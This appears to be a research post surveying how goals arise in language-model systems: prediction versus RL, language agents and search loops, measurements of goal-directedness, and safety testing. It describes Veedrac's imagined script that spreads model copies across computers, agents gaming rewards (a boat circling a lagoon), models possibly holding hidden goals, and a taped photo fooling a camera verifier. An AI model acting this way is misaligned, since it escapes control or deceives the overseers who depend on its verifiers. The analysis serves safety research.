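In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and nobody samples its output and scores the consequences. Training therefore gives it no incentive to make future text easier to predict or to prevent people from switching it off. This argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which does score the model's own output, so *Simulators* is a better guide to LLaMA-33B than to a current reasoning model.

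Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, take a similar view of pre-trained models but are less sure of it. They treat a prompt as evidence about the world, from which the model infers what text would probably come next. They expect a competent predictor to contain some internal optimisation, because it can't model everything and must allocate limited computation. They also consider the possibility that training produces an agent that predicts well only as a means to some other goal, which good predictions alone can't rule out. They think training on prediction is less likely to produce such an agent than training on a complicated objective such as satisfying human preferences, since prediction is simple to specify once a model has learned how the world works.

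Other writers locate the agent in the whole system. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) describes programs that store sentences about an agent's goals, beliefs and plans, and repeatedly call a language model to process them. It compares the language model to the agent's cerebral cortex. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (Hu and Shu, 2023) defines an agent by its goal, beliefs, world model and planning, with the language model as a "backend" that can implement any of these. RAP is one of the paper's main examples because its language model served as both agent and world model.

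In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac imagines such a system forming by accident. A user asks a very capable text predictor for a better way to get lots of paperclips. The model replies with a short script that would ask the model for ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the code. The user in the story doesn't run the script, but Veedrac imagines that if they had, copies of the model would have written more programs, coordinated with one another and spread across the available computers. The model produced the script because it was a good answer to the question, not because it wanted paperclips or set out to build an agent.

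The story assumes extraordinary competence, and the script does nothing until somebody runs it. One reader also commented on the essay that agency is not independent of optimisation power under any reasonable definition of the two. The example is still useful because the script has no verifier. The goal is in a sentence about paperclips that the script adds to every prompt, so a loop can pursue a goal without scoring anything.

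However, calling the loop the agent may overstate its role. If a model could score every partial plan exactly, almost no search would be needed. GPT-4 was partly in this position in Tree of Thoughts, where its trial calculations sometimes found the rest of the solution. One could argue that a model that proposes and evaluates steps competently is already planning, and that the program mostly keeps records. Kambhampati would disagree, since he makes outside critics responsible for a plan's correctness. The argument is also much weaker for RAP on Blocksworld, where LLaMA-33B's explicit judgements of its steps were a poor guide.

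A model can plan well without having a goal of its own. A chess coach can work out the best move for either side. GPT-4 looked for ways to make 24 because the prompt specified that number, and another prompt could have specified 25. The ability to plan can be in the weights while the goal comes from outside. Showing that a model has its own goal would require evidence that it favours some outcome across many situations where neither the prompt nor the verifier specifies it.

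### Measuring goal-directedness apart from ability

A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's results with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

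Each $R$ is an average result. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than random choice. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Random towers average 15 cm. If a model could average 17 cm given its skill at measuring blocks, but averages 16.5 cm, its score is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall, on average, as its measuring skill allows.

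To estimate "full use", Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of a task separately. They recorded how accurately the model estimated one block's height when that was its only task. The model could measure the block any number of times, with a typical error of 10% each time. A simulation then added errors as large as the model's to the heights of all the blocks and picked the two that appeared tallest. Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build the towers while random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it.

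They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, even on tasks with at most five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

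The score was different from ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but it did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests a fairly general tendency. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well short of what it could have built given its skill at measuring.

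A low score has several possible causes. For example, developers may have trained the model to give short answers or finish quickly, which would compete with careful measurement. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one, and all the tasks involved stacking blocks. Most importantly for the question of where goals come from, Everitt and colleagues measured only how fully a model pursued the goal in its prompt, not whether it had other goals.

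Everitt and colleagues also tested the models without search, and adding a search program could change the result considerably. For example, the program could require ten measurements of every block, which would supply the persistence that the model lacked. If an experimenter measured abilities on the model alone and results on the whole search system, the score could even exceed 1. Everitt and colleagues would interpret such a score as a misjudgement of the model's abilities, but in a search experiment it could instead indicate how much the search loop had added.

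A later paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in text before acting. The model had to move through small mazes to a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance.

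In some mazes the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model succeeded in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% without the key, but that difference could easily be chance. The result with the door removed is better evidence that an object associated with a goal can distract a model from the goal it was given.

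Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and several of the model's upcoming moves. This supports the view that a model can do some planning without an outside search. The prompt named the goal square, so the result isn't evidence of a goal independent of the prompt.

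### Testing what the weights can do

If a new verifier can direct the same weights to a new end, a safety test of one system may be weak evidence about another system built on the same model. The bare model may also seem less capable than it is. *Simulators* similarly argues that no benchmark can be expected to find the limit of a predictor's abilities, because another prompt might produce a better performance. Everitt and colleagues measured a gap between performance and ability with towers, finding that models estimated heights less accurately in the larger task than they were able to.

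Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model for an enhancement typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They warn that such enhancements may be difficult to govern because many people and organisations could add them to a released model. Developers can test their models with search, but they can't try every verifier that somebody might build later.

A test with search can also overstate what the model contributes. A tester who writes an exact checker for a dangerous task adds expert knowledge to the system, and a person without that knowledge could not build the same checker. Testers can respond by using verifiers that a likely misuser could obtain. In some computer attacks, the attacker can see from the target system whether an attempt worked, so checking results takes little expert knowledge. In biology, checking one step may take a laboratory and several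 weeks. Testing without search is therefore more likely to miss a serious risk for these computer attacks than for biology.

Pass@k is a useful estimate of what selection among complete answers could achieve, but tree search can exceed it, as the Game of 24 results showed.

### Inspecting the goal and the tree

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that systems built around language models are safer because people can read their goals. In one of their examples, developers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, it learned to keep circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets. A language agent could simply be told to finish. In another example, a program trained where keys were scarce and chests plentiful kept collecting keys when it had more than it needed. They expect language agents to distinguish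 such means from ends. Starting from a probability of about 10% that advanced AI would cause an existential catastrophe through misalignment, they estimate that language agents should lower it roughly tenfold.

GPT-OSS-20B's detours to useless keys count against part of this argument. The model had a written goal and an explanation of what keys and doors did, yet it sometimes treated reaching a key as a goal in itself. Its success rate in those mazes was still 98.9%, so the detours rarely led to failure.

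A verifier can also bring back the problem a written goal was meant to avoid. If a program scores boat routes by the number of targets hit, a search will favour routes that stay in the lagoon, even if the prompt tells the generator to finish the race. The goal is also easy to read only when the verifier is simple. Anyone can inspect a program that picks the lowest price, but a trained reward model stores its standard in weights that are as hard to interpret as the generator's.

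A comment on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay raises another concern, the security of the language model inside the system. A readable goal does not help much if some input can make the model misinterpret it. Paul Christiano worried about attacks on the underlying model when he worked on a partly similar design, and the protections he proposed were burdensome.

The search tree is a more reliable record than a model's account of its own reasoning, but only of what the program did. It lists the candidates, the branches the program dropped, and the scores that determined its choices. It doesn't show why the model proposed a step or gave it a high score. Arghal and colleagues could read several planned moves from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Its written reasoning may still have been accurate, and it did affect the model, since the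 activity afterwards was more closely tied to the next move.

Hubinger and colleagues add that to trust a predictor's chain of reasoning, we need to know what kind of reasoner it is predicting at each step. Tree search makes this harder because every branch starts from a different text.

### Plans that only look good

A search selects for whatever the verifier scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. Hubinger and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a model predicts what a security camera will show. The camera can show the same picture whether the diamond stays in its vault or a thief takes it and puts a screen in front of the camera. A program that chooses actions by the predicted picture would then rate the two outcomes equally.

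More search can make this worse. Suppose the predicted camera view shows a diamond 90% of the time under ordinary security plans, and every time under a plan to tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens. If the generator proposes the photograph once in 1,000 samples, a search with 10 samples will choose it about 1% of the time, and a search with 1,000 samples about 63% of the time. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the verifier ranks the photograph first whenever the model proposes it.

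Best-of-N picks overrated answers in the same way, but here the error comes from the limits of what the verifier can observe, so averaging repeated scores would not remove it. A second camera or a person who opens the vault would help, unless the plan fooled them too.

A small search offers some protection. With best-of-16, the program would choose the photograph no more than 1.6% of the time. This protection depends on the generator's ordinary proposals being mostly acceptable, and a small search gives up some of the benefit of searching. It also offers less protection in tree search, which can amplify rare plans much more.

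Hubinger and colleagues suggest using a predictor to continue the work of a trustworthy person, for example by predicting what a careful researcher would write after a year on a problem. They prefer this to planning directly on predicted observations. That person's aims, rather than a score for how the result looks, would then shape the plan. They acknowledge that such a system could plan only about as well as the people it predicts. It might also divide a problem in ways that suit a person but not the model, which could leave it less effective than a system free to choose its own steps.
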